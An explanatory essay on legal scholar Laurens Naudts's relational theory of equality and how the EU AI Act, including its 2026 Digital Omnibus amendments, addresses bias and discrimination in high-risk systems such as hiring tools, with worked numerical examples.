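# Laurens Naudts on equality and fundamental rights under the EU AI Act

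## Who is Laurens Naudts, and what does the EU AI Act do?

Laurens Naudts is a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam. He studies equality in a society where companies and public authorities use algorithms to classify people, rank them and decide what they get. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers, among other things, software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps a welfare office decide on a claim. Naudts often discusses such cases.

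In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) argues that everyone should have an effective opportunity to help shape the rules of the digital systems that govern their lives. He thinks legislation falls short of that when it leaves the general rules to industry or to "opaque standardization bodies". He also finds statistical fixes insufficient. Using a fairness metric, which compares a system's results or errors between groups, may even out who gets a loan at one moment without changing who was in a position to apply.

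The Act is a natural test of these demands because its drafters promised a high level of protection for fundamental rights but built the law on a product safety model, in which manufacturers do much of the checking and technical committees supply the detail. In *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, Naudts and Vedder (2025) write that the Act gives considerable power to the companies that develop AI systems and to standards bodies. They warn that industry will mostly decide what counts as fair unless the public, civil society and academics can contest the choices these companies and bodies make.

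### Naudts's work

Naudts joined KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law in 2014. His doctoral project there ran from December 2017 to January 2023, according to his researchportal.be page, *Laurens Naudts*. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at Amsterdam's AI, Media and Democracy Lab and its Institute for Information Law, and remains affiliated with Leuven as a senior researcher, according to his Internet Policy Review author page, *Laurens Naudts*. His University of Amsterdam profile, *L.P.A. (Laurens) Naudts*, also lists an advisory role with the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

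Naudts sets out most of his thinking on equality in three texts. The longest is his doctoral thesis, *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* (2023), in which he treats equality as moral, relational and distributive, and uses the concept to examine European non-discrimination law. The 2024 conference paper grew partly out of that thesis and relies on the work of the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. An essay on the blog Transformative Private Law places the paper, along with Salomé Viljoen's theory of democratic data governance, among the most seminal attempts to bring relational equality into data law. The third text is the handbook chapter with Anton Vedder. Much of his other recent work is collaborative and concerns media. It includes papers on the Act's transparency rules for AI-generated journalism, 2024 recommendations on general-purpose AI models from a workshop with the organisation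 AlgorithmWatch, and a 2025 article on recommender systems under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The EU adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, about a year and a half after Naudts finished his doctorate. He presented the conference paper in the first week of that month, and it never mentions the Act. The handbook chapter cites the final Act only in one short passage with a footnote. Nothing on the University of Amsterdam's list of his publications deals specifically with equality under the final Act. Naudts has given a general theory and one pointed remark about who holds power under the Act, so readers who want his view of a particular article will mostly have to infer it from the theory.

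### A product-safety law with a second purpose

Since the 1980s, EU law on products such as toys and lifts has set essential requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to standards written by European standards organisations. If a manufacturer follows the relevant standards, its product is legally presumed to comply. In many cases the manufacturer checks the product itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, but riskier products need an independent check first. The product can then be sold in any member state, and national inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, intervene if something looks wrong.

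The AI Act extends this arrangement to the AI systems that lawmakers considered risky. The commercial purpose is to let any system that complies with one set of rules circulate throughout the single market. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the Commission's 2021 proposal, describes a framework designed for the free movement of AI systems that also gives a major role to fundamental rights. Both aims remain in the final text. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, quote its first recital, which couples the uptake of trustworthy AI with "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights".

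The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which has a formal role in supervising the Act, describes the second aim, protecting fundamental rights, as an addition to the existing product-safety framework and a new task for the authorities. The task is difficult because people disagree about what makes a hiring procedure fair, whereas engineers can agree on the load a lift cable must bear. The available fairness metrics can also conflict with one another. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for equality bodies (national public institutions that promote equal treatment and assist victims of discrimination), has a section on whether standards will end up deciding when an AI system is too biased, which is close to Naudts's own worry.

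### The tiers

The duties the Act imposes depend on what an AI system is for and how much harm it could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk.

The top tier contains nine banned practices. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places. The ninth ban, added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Several of these bans have conditions and exceptions, so they are narrower than these short descriptions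 suggest.

The next tier is high-risk systems, which the Act permits only under strict duties. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products already covered by EU safety law, such as an AI component that keeps a surgical robot safe. Others are high-risk because the Act lists them under sensitive areas, which include education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. The list covers software that sorts CVs and most credit scoring of individuals. Nearly everything in the Act that bears on unequal treatment in ordinary life concerns these listed systems.

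A third tier carries only transparency duties. For example, people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act places no comparable duties on the remaining systems, such as spam filters and most video games, though other laws still apply to them.

General-purpose models have their own rules, separate from the four levels. One such model can underlie many products, as a large language model may support a chatbot, a translation tool and a recruitment assistant. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect the EU as a whole. If a firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a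 general-purpose model, the tool is a high-risk system and the firm must also meet the duties for that tier.

### Who carries the duties, and what falls outside

Most of the Act's duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a risk-scoring tool to a city's welfare department, the company is the provider and the department is the deployer. But a department that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties.

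The heavier duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. This makes sense if the problem is a faulty product, but less obviously so if the problem is how a welfare office treats claimants, since much of that depends on what the office does with the system's score. The claimant is neither provider nor deployer. The Act treats her as an affected person, with a few rights and no part in the design. Her position is especially important to examine for a theory like Naudts's, which begins from the relationship between those who build or run systems and those who live under them.

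Some systems fall outside the Act entirely. The Act defines an AI system by its autonomy, possible adaptiveness and capability to infer, and Shrishak and Pénicaud expect some organisations to argue that their automated systems don't meet this definition. They urge equality bodies to resist that reading and to treat adaptiveness as optional. This matters because even a simple scoring system in a benefits office can do a lot of harm. They also note that the Act does not cover research and development until a system reaches the market or enters service, so a company may develop and test even a banned practice until then.

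### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. In 2026 the EU amended both the text and this timetable through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
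| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on sexual images without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that belong to regulated products |

The last two rows show the postponed dates. Under the original Act, the duties for the listed areas would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the amendment had moved the high-risk duties to the two later dates. The split between listed areas and products follows the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which set the same dates as final deadlines for these two groups.

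This delays the part of the Act that matters most for equality. As of December 2026, an employer in the EU can use software to rank applicants without having to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties, and those duties will not apply for another year. The employer must still obey non-discrimination law, which is much older and applies whether a person or a machine does the ranking.

### EU non-discrimination law in brief

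The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union stands at the top of this body of law. Article 20 provides that everyone is equal before the law. Article 21 forbids discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, along with several others. The words "such as" leave the list open. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and the member states when they apply EU law, so a job applicant or a tenant will usually rely on a more specific law.

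The more specific rules are in a handful of equality directives, which each member state has to turn into national law. They forbid discrimination on six protected grounds, but some grounds are protected in more areas of life than others. The protection for racial or ethnic origin covers employment, social protection, education, and goods and services. For sex, it covers employment, social security, and goods and services. For religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, it covers only employment and occupation. A bank whose software rejects loan applicants because of their ethnic origin therefore breaks EU equality law, while a bank that rejects them because of their religion may not, though national law often goes further.

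Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground. A recruitment tool that deducts points from applicants because they are women is a clear example. The law allows very few exceptions and applies whether or not anyone meant harm.

Indirect discrimination is subtler, and probably more common where algorithms are involved. It occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, a hiring tool that rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history doesn't use sex as a criterion, but it will reject more women than men if more women have taken time off to raise children. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. This defence matters a great deal because a company can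 often point to some statistical link between the criterion and performance at work.

Both concepts need a protected ground, and the directives, unlike the Charter, have a closed list of grounds. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Danish childminder who said he had lost his job because of his weight. It held that obesity is not itself a protected ground, though it can amount to a disability if it limits a person's working life for a long time. Such gaps matter more when algorithms are used, because algorithms can sort people by traits that legislators never thought to list.

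The Act leaves this older law in place, and scholars are still working out how the two relate. Lamprinoudis (2025), in *It Takes (At Least) Two to Tango*, reports a widespread view that non-discrimination law is ill-suited to AI and suggests that the Act may complement it. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, sees only a supporting role for the Act: it regulates bias in the technical sense, while the older rules still determine whether someone has suffered discrimination. A woman who suspects that a hiring tool marked her down because of her sex would therefore bring her discrimination claim under the law that implements the directives, even if the tool's provider had met every duty in the Act.

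## What does Naudts mean by equality?

Naudts uses "equality" for three related ideals, which he sets out in his thesis, *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* The moral ideal is equal concern and respect for everyone. The relational ideal is that people stand as equals in their dealings with one another and with institutions. The distributive ideal is equal access to the goods that matter for justice, such as income or opportunities. Philosophers often build a theory around either the relational or the distributive ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as separate strands of egalitarianism and notes that distributive egalitarians disagree about whether to equalize resources, welfare, opportunities or something else. Naudts keeps all three ideals but relies mostly on the relational one in his later writing.

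### Fairness as the absence of arbitrariness

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter Naudts wrote with Anton Vedder, starts from the common view that a procedure is unfair when it arbitrarily favours one person or group over another. It takes three readings of "arbitrary" from the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman.

On one reading, a decision is arbitrary if nobody could have predicted it. An employer could avoid arbitrariness in this sense by publishing exactly how its hiring software scores applicants. But if the formula puts a marginalised group at a heavy disadvantage, publishing it only helps members of that group predict that they will be rejected.

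Another reading is that a decision is arbitrary if no rule fixed in advance constrains it. On this reading, the caseworker who overrides the system to help an unemployed relative acts arbitrarily. Software does well by this standard because it applies the same instructions to everyone, including when those instructions are harmful. Even a neural network follows some method unless its designers add randomness.

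The last reading equates arbitrariness with irrationality, so whoever treats people differently must give a reasonable justification. This comes closest to the old legal principle of treating like cases alike. It looks more demanding because people can question a rule's content as well as its application. But the purpose of data analysis is to find relevant differences between people. Naudts and Vedder quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who observes that data science is mainly a search for correlations and so can make almost any attribute seem relevant. An AI system could therefore be predictable, consistent and well supported by data, and still exclude one group from jobs or benefits.

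These standards are all procedural. They concern how someone makes a decision and leave open what the decision should achieve. A substantive standard names a goal, for instance that hiring software should not keep oppressed groups from taking part in social life. Naudts and Vedder think people nearly always have some such goal in mind when they call an algorithm unfair. They still value procedure, since consistency respects people's legitimate expectations whatever the goal is. But they want a society to state its goal first and then design procedures to serve it. For example, the more an AI system can interfere with someone's life choices, the more safeguards there should be for reviewing the system.

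### Why impartial rules take sides

Simply being impartial isn't necessarily safer than having a goal. Naudts and Vedder give the example of an automated system that fines drivers for speeding. It fines politicians and ordinary citizens alike, which is good, but it also fines a driver rushing to the hospital to see a sick relative. Whoever wrote the rule decided that a driver's reasons don't count, and the system's impartiality makes that decision easy to overlook.

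Naudts and Vedder find the same problem in hiring software that ignores gender and ethnicity. The employer still has to rank applicants, usually by merit, and so has to define a good employee. They follow Iris Marion Young, who argued that such definitions reward people who share the evaluator's values and display the behaviour and temperament the evaluator likes. People also develop their talents under very unequal conditions. A colour-blind rule can therefore favour the majority while appearing neutral. Naudts and Vedder conclude that gender or ethnicity is sometimes a relevant criterion, as when lawmakers require AI developers to take positive action for a disadvantaged group. A designer who took positive action without such a requirement would run some legal risk, because the EU's Court of Justice has been strict about when it is lawful.

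### From shares to relationships

Naudts and Vedder turn first to the American philosopher John Rawls for a substantive goal. Rawls asked which principles free and equal people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would have in it. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would then accept social and economic inequalities only where these benefit the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. Naudts and Vedder think a regulator could use this principle in AI policy to choose between two possible designs, preferring the one more likely to help the worst off.

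Relational critics question Rawls's treatment of justice as a matter of who holds which goods. They argue that rights, opportunities and power depend on how people treat each other, so nobody can hand them out like money. Citizens with equal political liberties on paper may still lack an equal say if others dismiss them because of a stereotype.

The chapter discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used risk-scoring algorithms to assess applications. Some of these algorithms were based on the assumption that ethnic minorities and people in poverty were more likely to commit fraud. Naudts and Vedder hold that such misrepresentation is unjust regardless of the outcome, whereas a purely distributive account locates the injustice in what families lost. On their view, the scoring would presumably be an injustice even to a family that kept its benefits.

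This may be slightly unfair to Rawls. As Naudts and Vedder note, his list of goods includes the social bases of self-respect, and the people who choose his principles regard one another as sources of legitimate claims. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) presents an objection to algorithms on that basis, arguing that justice requires treating people as free and that a system without a mind cannot do so. So a Rawlsian could make something like the relational complaint. This does little to weaken the position of Naudts, who wants relational equality to supplement fair distribution, but it suggests that the two camps are closer than they appear in the chapter.

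### Oppression and domination

In his 2024 conference paper, Naudts bases the relational side of equality on Young's work. Young held that justice should promote self-development and self-determination. Self-development means being able to learn and use satisfying skills, and to express one's experiences where others will listen. Self-determination means being able to take part in setting the rules one lives under. Oppression obstructs self-development, and domination obstructs self-determination.

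Young divided oppression into five forms, and Naudts finds each of them in the digital economy. Exploitation occurs when one group works under the control of others and for their benefit. His main example is workers in low-income countries who label violent, hateful or sexual material so that language models produce less of it. They often have little psychological support, and automated management systems pay them by the task, which pushes them to view more of this material. He also cites Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that collected eye scans from people in poor communities. Reporters found in 2022 that most of these people were not its intended users.

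Powerlessness means having no authority over the rules and purposes of one's own activity. Companies listen to engineers and lawyers but treat data labelling as menial work. More broadly, a few organisations hold what Naudts calls the power to "datafy", meaning that they decide what data to collect, which systems to build and whom to apply them to. He adds that someone who is no good with computers but has political influence isn't powerless in Young's sense, whereas a person in poverty may have neither digital access nor anyone to speak for them.

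Marginalisation shuts people out of social and economic life. Boston's Street Bump app used the motion sensors in residents' phones to find potholes. Poorer residents were less likely to own a smartphone, and ownership among older residents could be as low as 16 percent, so the app collected the least data on the streets of people with the fewest resources. Naudts doesn't conclude that the city should have collected more data, because some people, such as sex workers or political dissidents, have good reason to stay out of a database, and he thinks their undocumented needs still count. Welfare claimants often have the opposite problem, because they have to give up their privacy to get help.

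His examples of cultural imperialism and violence are connected. Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group makes its experience the norm and marks everyone else as deviant. Designers of airport body scanners assumed that every body fits one of two types, and the machines flagged transgender and gender-nonconforming travellers as security threats. Violence, in Young's sense, includes living with the expectation of an attack or humiliation that society tolerates. Transgender travellers have to expect an invasive search, which other travellers might also face if a scanner is faulty.

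Domination is being vulnerable to arbitrary interference by someone else. Naudts follows Young, who drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit, in holding that people can be dominated even if no one interferes with them. For example, if no enforceable law stops an online service from changing its algorithm at will, its users are dominated even if the company never does.

Naudts uses "arbitrary" here in a different sense from before. A well-documented platform might not be arbitrary if the test is predictability, consistency and rationality. Naudts objects that its owners chose the rules without involving the people affected or taking account of their considered interests. This is probably the most important step in his theory, because it shifts the complaint from bad decisions to who gets to make them.

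### Groups without a protected ground

Naudts argues that classification by software can create new groups of victims in addition to the familiar ones. Employers have always sorted applicants, but software applies categories more uniformly and makes them easy to store, share and reuse for other purposes. Data analysis also finds categories no person would have thought of. These need not describe anyone accurately or have any causal link to the task, since a correlation is usually enough. A label can then stay with people and affect their opportunities and even how they see themselves.

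*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a lender whose software judges applicants' trustworthiness by their keystrokes as they fill in an online form. Applicants whose typing counts against them form a group only in the lender's records. They have no shared history, and most will never know they belong to the group. Naudts and Vedder ask why the law should scrutinise only interference based on membership of a socially recognised group if the aim is fair opportunity or equal standing for everyone.

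This is difficult for EU non-discrimination law to address because typing speed is not on the directives' closed list of protected grounds. A claimant might show that the keystroke rule disadvantages older people or people with a disability and argue indirect discrimination, at least in the fields the directives cover. If the affected group does not overlap with a protected one, the claimant cannot make that argument. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) raise the same difficulty in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, noting that algorithms can generate new categories of people from seemingly innocuous characteristics.

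An open list of grounds would help somewhat. According to Dignity & Democracy (2026), a site at the University of Exeter, non-discrimination clauses written after 1945 typically paired named grounds with a catch-all such as "other status". The court in Strasbourg has used the catch-all in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights to extend protection to age and sexual orientation. But according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about that court, a claimant can't invoke Article 14 alone and has to connect the unequal treatment to another Convention right. An open list also wouldn't much help someone who doesn't know that her typing counted against her.

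In his thesis, Naudts examines whom EU and Convention law protect, against which inequalities, and how judges weigh equality against competing values. Others are more hopeful about the existing rules. In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, Xenidis finds three central incompatibilities between EU equality law and algorithmic discrimination, but argues that judges and scholars could make the law more resilient by reinterpreting some of its concepts in light of their purpose.

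Naudts reserves the word "oppressed" for social groups that face related barriers across many areas of life. He calls the wider condition "digital vulnerability", a term he takes from Natali Helberger and others. A bad typist rejected by the keystroke system may have a legitimate complaint, but oppressed groups have a stronger claim to attention and resources. Without this distinction, his theory would treat every unwelcome classification as a grave injustice, and no employer or welfare office could function under it.

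### What fairness metrics miss

Developers usually respond to unequal results by "debiasing" a system, which means adjusting its data or design until it meets some fairness metric. Naudts grants that this has merit. His main objection concerns who is in a position to apply.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a town would benefit from a business loan. Fewer of the women have savings or a credit history, so 400 men apply but only 100 women do. The bank's software approves half of each group. Because the approval rates are equal, the system passes a common fairness test, yet 200 men and only 50 women get loans. The test doesn't count the 900 women who didn't apply. Naudts would also consider what a loan makes possible, as he does with hiring, where a rejected applicant loses everything a job makes possible.

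Someone also has to choose between conflicting fairness metrics. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants would repay a loan. A bank with perfect foresight could lend to exactly those people and make no errors, but it would approve men more often. To approve 50 of each, it would have to refuse ten men who would repay and lend to ten women who would not. Mathematics can't settle which policy is fairer. Naudts and Vedder cite Wachter and two colleagues, who distinguish metrics that preserve existing bias from metrics that can help transform it. Bias-preserving metrics tend to lock in society's existing inequalities.

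A metric that compares groups along one characteristic can also hide disparities. Naudts and Vedder cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A developer who checked results by sex alone could miss how badly a system performs for this group. Even a system with perfect scores may depend on exploitative labour. Naudts and Vedder mention reports from 2023 that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of harmful content to poorly paid workers in Kenya, and they doubt whether a system is fair if its makers removed bias in this way.

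### Is the standard definite enough to apply?

Relational equality gives a judge or inspector few definite criteria for reaching a decision about a particular system. Loidl (2025), in a dissertation on egalitarian relationships, writes that philosophers have yet to address many fundamental questions about equality as a social ideal. Capellà i Ricart (2025), discussing the AI Act's rules on data and redress, finds that concepts such as structural discrimination and intersectionality are not always easy to translate for people who build AI.

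There is a good case for measurable standards. A developer can test a system against a number before selling it, a rejected applicant can use the result as evidence, and inspectors in two countries can check the same system and reach the same result. Without numbers, a company can describe its inclusive design process at length without revealing the results. Proving indirect discrimination already involves comparing how a rule affects different groups, so a metric can help, although *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) cautions that the overlap between technical and legal notions of fairness is often unclear. Some of Naudts's own best evidence also comes from measurement, which is how Buolamwini and Gebru revealed the errors on darker-skinned women.

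Naudts could accept nearly all of this. He writes that society must evaluate the effects of individual systems, and he objects to metrics mainly when people treat them as the whole of justice. A reasonable way to combine the two positions is to treat a bad score as evidence of a problem, but not to treat a good score as proof that there is none.

Naudts has also defended a certain vagueness. In *Algorithmic Governance*, a blog post he wrote as a doctoral researcher, he suggested that a "fluent" concept like fairness might suit algorithms best, because nobody yet knew their long-term effects and people could re-evaluate such a concept periodically. This is sensible advice for a legislature, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know today whether its product is lawful, or to an applicant who has just lost a job because of that product.

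Still, courts manage to apply broad standards more often than this objection implies. The Oxford law professor Sandra Fredman has developed a framework for substantive equality that considers stigma and people's voice in decisions as well as material disadvantage, and its international influence is growing, according to the University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law*. Judges in Strasbourg have been developing an approach to stereotyping, particularly of people with disabilities, as Lorena Sosa describes on Strasbourg Observers. Stereotyping is close to what Naudts means by misrepresentation, so judges already know how to handle at least part of his relational standard.

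Domination may be the easiest of Naudts's concepts to apply, though he doesn't say so. An inspector can ask whether any enforceable rule limits what a company may do with its system, and whether the people affected can challenge it. Oppression is harder to apply because it arises from many institutions at once, while a court usually examines one employer and one piece of software.

The most serious gap is that neither the chapter nor the conference paper offers a rule for deciding which of Naudts's ideals should give way when they conflict. For example, a welfare office might use intrusive data collection to find poor families who are missing out on benefits and get more money to them. This would increase distributive equality but quite possibly reduce relational equality. Naudts recognises the dilemma when he writes about claimants who must give up privacy to get help.

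## Do the Act's risk tiers and high-risk duties protect equality?

In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that scores job applications and draws up a shortlist. A private retail chain uses it on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 180 of the women. A woman's chance of being shortlisted is therefore 0.6 times a man's. Neither company intended this. The example assumes that the Act's high-risk duties already apply, although they won't cover hiring tools until December 2027.

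A court hearing an indirect discrimination claim would ask whether the chain could justify that 0.6 ratio. The AI Act instead regulates what the software company does before selling the tool and what the chain does while using it, and it sets no ratio that a tool has to reach. US federal agencies, since 1978, have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Act therefore helps the women in this example only if the steps it requires would reveal the gap and make somebody deal with it.

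### How a hiring tool becomes high-risk

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the 2026 changes. Under Article 6, the hiring tool is high-risk by default because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The software company, as the tool's provider, can avoid this classification only through Article 6(3).

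That provision exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, look for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need prior approval.

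The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) fears that this "filter" will become a loophole. For FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025 about systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They also held a few focus groups and interviews with rights holders. Some interviewees thought the filter would exempt their system, and people describing the same system sometimes classified it differently. FRA points out that preparatory work can still shape a decision. Software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish her country of origin might count as preparatory, but if it gets the country wrong and no official notices, she could be refused protection. FRA wants the Commission to define the filter narrowly and, if providers interpret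 it too broadly, to use its power to delete some of the filter's conditions.

The danger is probably smaller for hiring tools, because Article 6(3) also provides that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, and scoring job applicants fits that definition almost exactly. The software company therefore couldn't avoid its duties by calling the shortlist "preparatory". A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption, though it could still do some harm if it garbled foreign diplomas. The Commission was due to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), draft guidelines appeared around the same time as the final text of the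 amendments, which dates from July.

### What stays off the list

The high-risk duties do not apply to systems outside the listed uses, however unequal their results. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council give an example of bias in systems that are not high-risk. They write that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can effectively prevent certain groups from accessing public services.

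The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already there. Under Article 7, it must consider factors including whether a system could disproportionately affect a particular group, whether people can realistically opt out, and how far there is "an imbalance of power" between them and the deployer. Naudts doesn't discuss Article 7, but these factors are closer to his concerns than anything else in the high-risk rules, because they concern people's position as well as the accuracy of a result. However, they only help determine which uses are listed. Once a hiring tool is listed, no article requires anyone to reduce the imbalance of power between an employer and an applicant.

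FRA warns that the Act's definition of an AI system might also exclude systems using logistic regression, a basic statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome. A company could build a CV-scoring tool this way, and FRA's earlier research found that such systems can discriminate too.

### What the provider must do about bias

Article 9 requires the software company to run a risk management process throughout the tool's life. The company must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and test the tool before selling it. A competent company would surely list sex discrimination among the risks of a hiring tool, and so would have good reason to compare results for men and women.

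But Article 9 only covers risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by supplying technical information. If fewer women have the experience the chain wants because they have had fewer chances to get it, Article 9 doesn't cover that inequality, nor does it cover the women who never applied. The remaining risk must also be "acceptable", and in practice the provider makes that judgement. Naudts recommends asking "who" questions of any system, such as who decides and whose viewpoint becomes the norm. He doesn't discuss Article 9, but under it the software company makes most of the decisions and its viewpoint mostly becomes the norm.

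Article 10 requires the company to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the tool. The company must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure. If the tool learned from ten years of managers' promotion decisions, for example, the company would have to examine the assumption that promotion reflects ability, since it may partly reflect whom those managers liked. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about definitions of a good employee, so this is one place where the Act gives a regulator a basis for acting on Naudts's concerns.

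Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that the Act never defines "bias" and borrows a 2021 Commission definition, which covers systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. That definition may be too narrow for the example, because if the tool accurately predicts past managers' preferences, the company can argue that the tool makes no errors.

The rules on bias are also uneven. Article 10 covers the data behind every trained high-risk system, but Article 15 addresses biased outputs only in systems that keep learning after sale, where earlier outputs can distort later ones. If the company stops its tool from learning before selling it, that part of Article 15 doesn't apply. Article 9's general testing duty would still cover the tool's results, but it doesn't specify a test for bias.

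### Which test, and for which women?

Article 9 requires providers to test a tool against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose. The Article doesn't specify which ones to use, and that choice can determine whether the tool passes.

Suppose 500 of the men and 300 of the women meet the advertised requirements, and the tool shortlists 300 of these men and 180 of these women, but nobody else. Men and women then do equally well on a measure that compares only qualified applicants, because 60 percent of each group is selected. On the simpler measure, which compares everyone who applied, the ratio is still 0.6. The company could truthfully report the first result, and nobody would have to ask whether a requirement such as five years' unbroken experience was necessary for the job.

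Meding describes the risk that developers will pick whichever metric makes a system look fair, a practice he and others call "fairness hacking". The duty to set metrics in advance makes this a little harder but doesn't prevent it, since a company can run informal trials first and then formally adopt the test it knows the system will pass.

A comparison of men and women can also hide a worse result for some women. Suppose 200 of the female applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the tool shortlists 16 of them, or 8 percent, while it shortlists 164 of the other 800, or 20.5 percent. The total is still 180, but the minority women's shortlisting rate is only about 0.27 times the rate for men as a whole. Article 10 refers to "groups of persons" but doesn't say that a provider must test combinations of characteristics. One of its triggers is discrimination prohibited under EU law, and Meding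 reports that it remains unsettled whether the Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination as a distinct form.

The other trigger, a negative impact on fundamental rights, is broader. The Charter's list of grounds is open, so one could argue that a provider should also look for harm to people whom no equality directive protects, such as the credit applicants in Naudts and Vedder's example whose typing style counts against them. Neither Naudts nor Vedder makes this argument about Article 10, and a provider might well resist it.

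### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company can't compare ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the software company could calculate the 0.6 under the ordinary data protection rules. It would probably need the permission in Article 4a to calculate the 0.27. The 2026 amendments created Article 4a by moving and widening a rule from Article 10.

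The company may process sensitive data to find and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The old rule applied only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, but states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. The article therefore allows the retail chain to test the tool by ethnicity but does not require it to.

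The ban on sharing could make bias harder to correct. If the chain holds data on applicants' ethnicity, it apparently can't use Article 4a to send those records to the software company. The chain would then have the evidence of bias but couldn't retrain the tool, which only the software company could do.

Naudts warns that calls for diversity should not become calls for more data collection. He doesn't discuss this permission. He might accept it because it is narrow and temporary, and because refusing to measure can also leave a minority invisible, but his remarks about people who have good reason to stay out of databases suggest that he would not.

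### Technical standards and self-assessment

For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance before it puts the CE mark on the system. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks to see it. A provider that follows the European standards would be presumed to comply, but those standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council cite the delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

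A standard could settle much of what the articles leave open, such as which fairness metric suits a hiring tool, how large a gap calls for correction, and whether to test minority women separately. A technical committee would then be making political choices about equality, which Naudts objects to. If the standard doesn't address these questions, each provider will make those choices alone. That seems worse for applicants, because two companies could sell tools with the same 0.6 ratio and report quite different results. With a public standard, critics would at least have one text to dispute.

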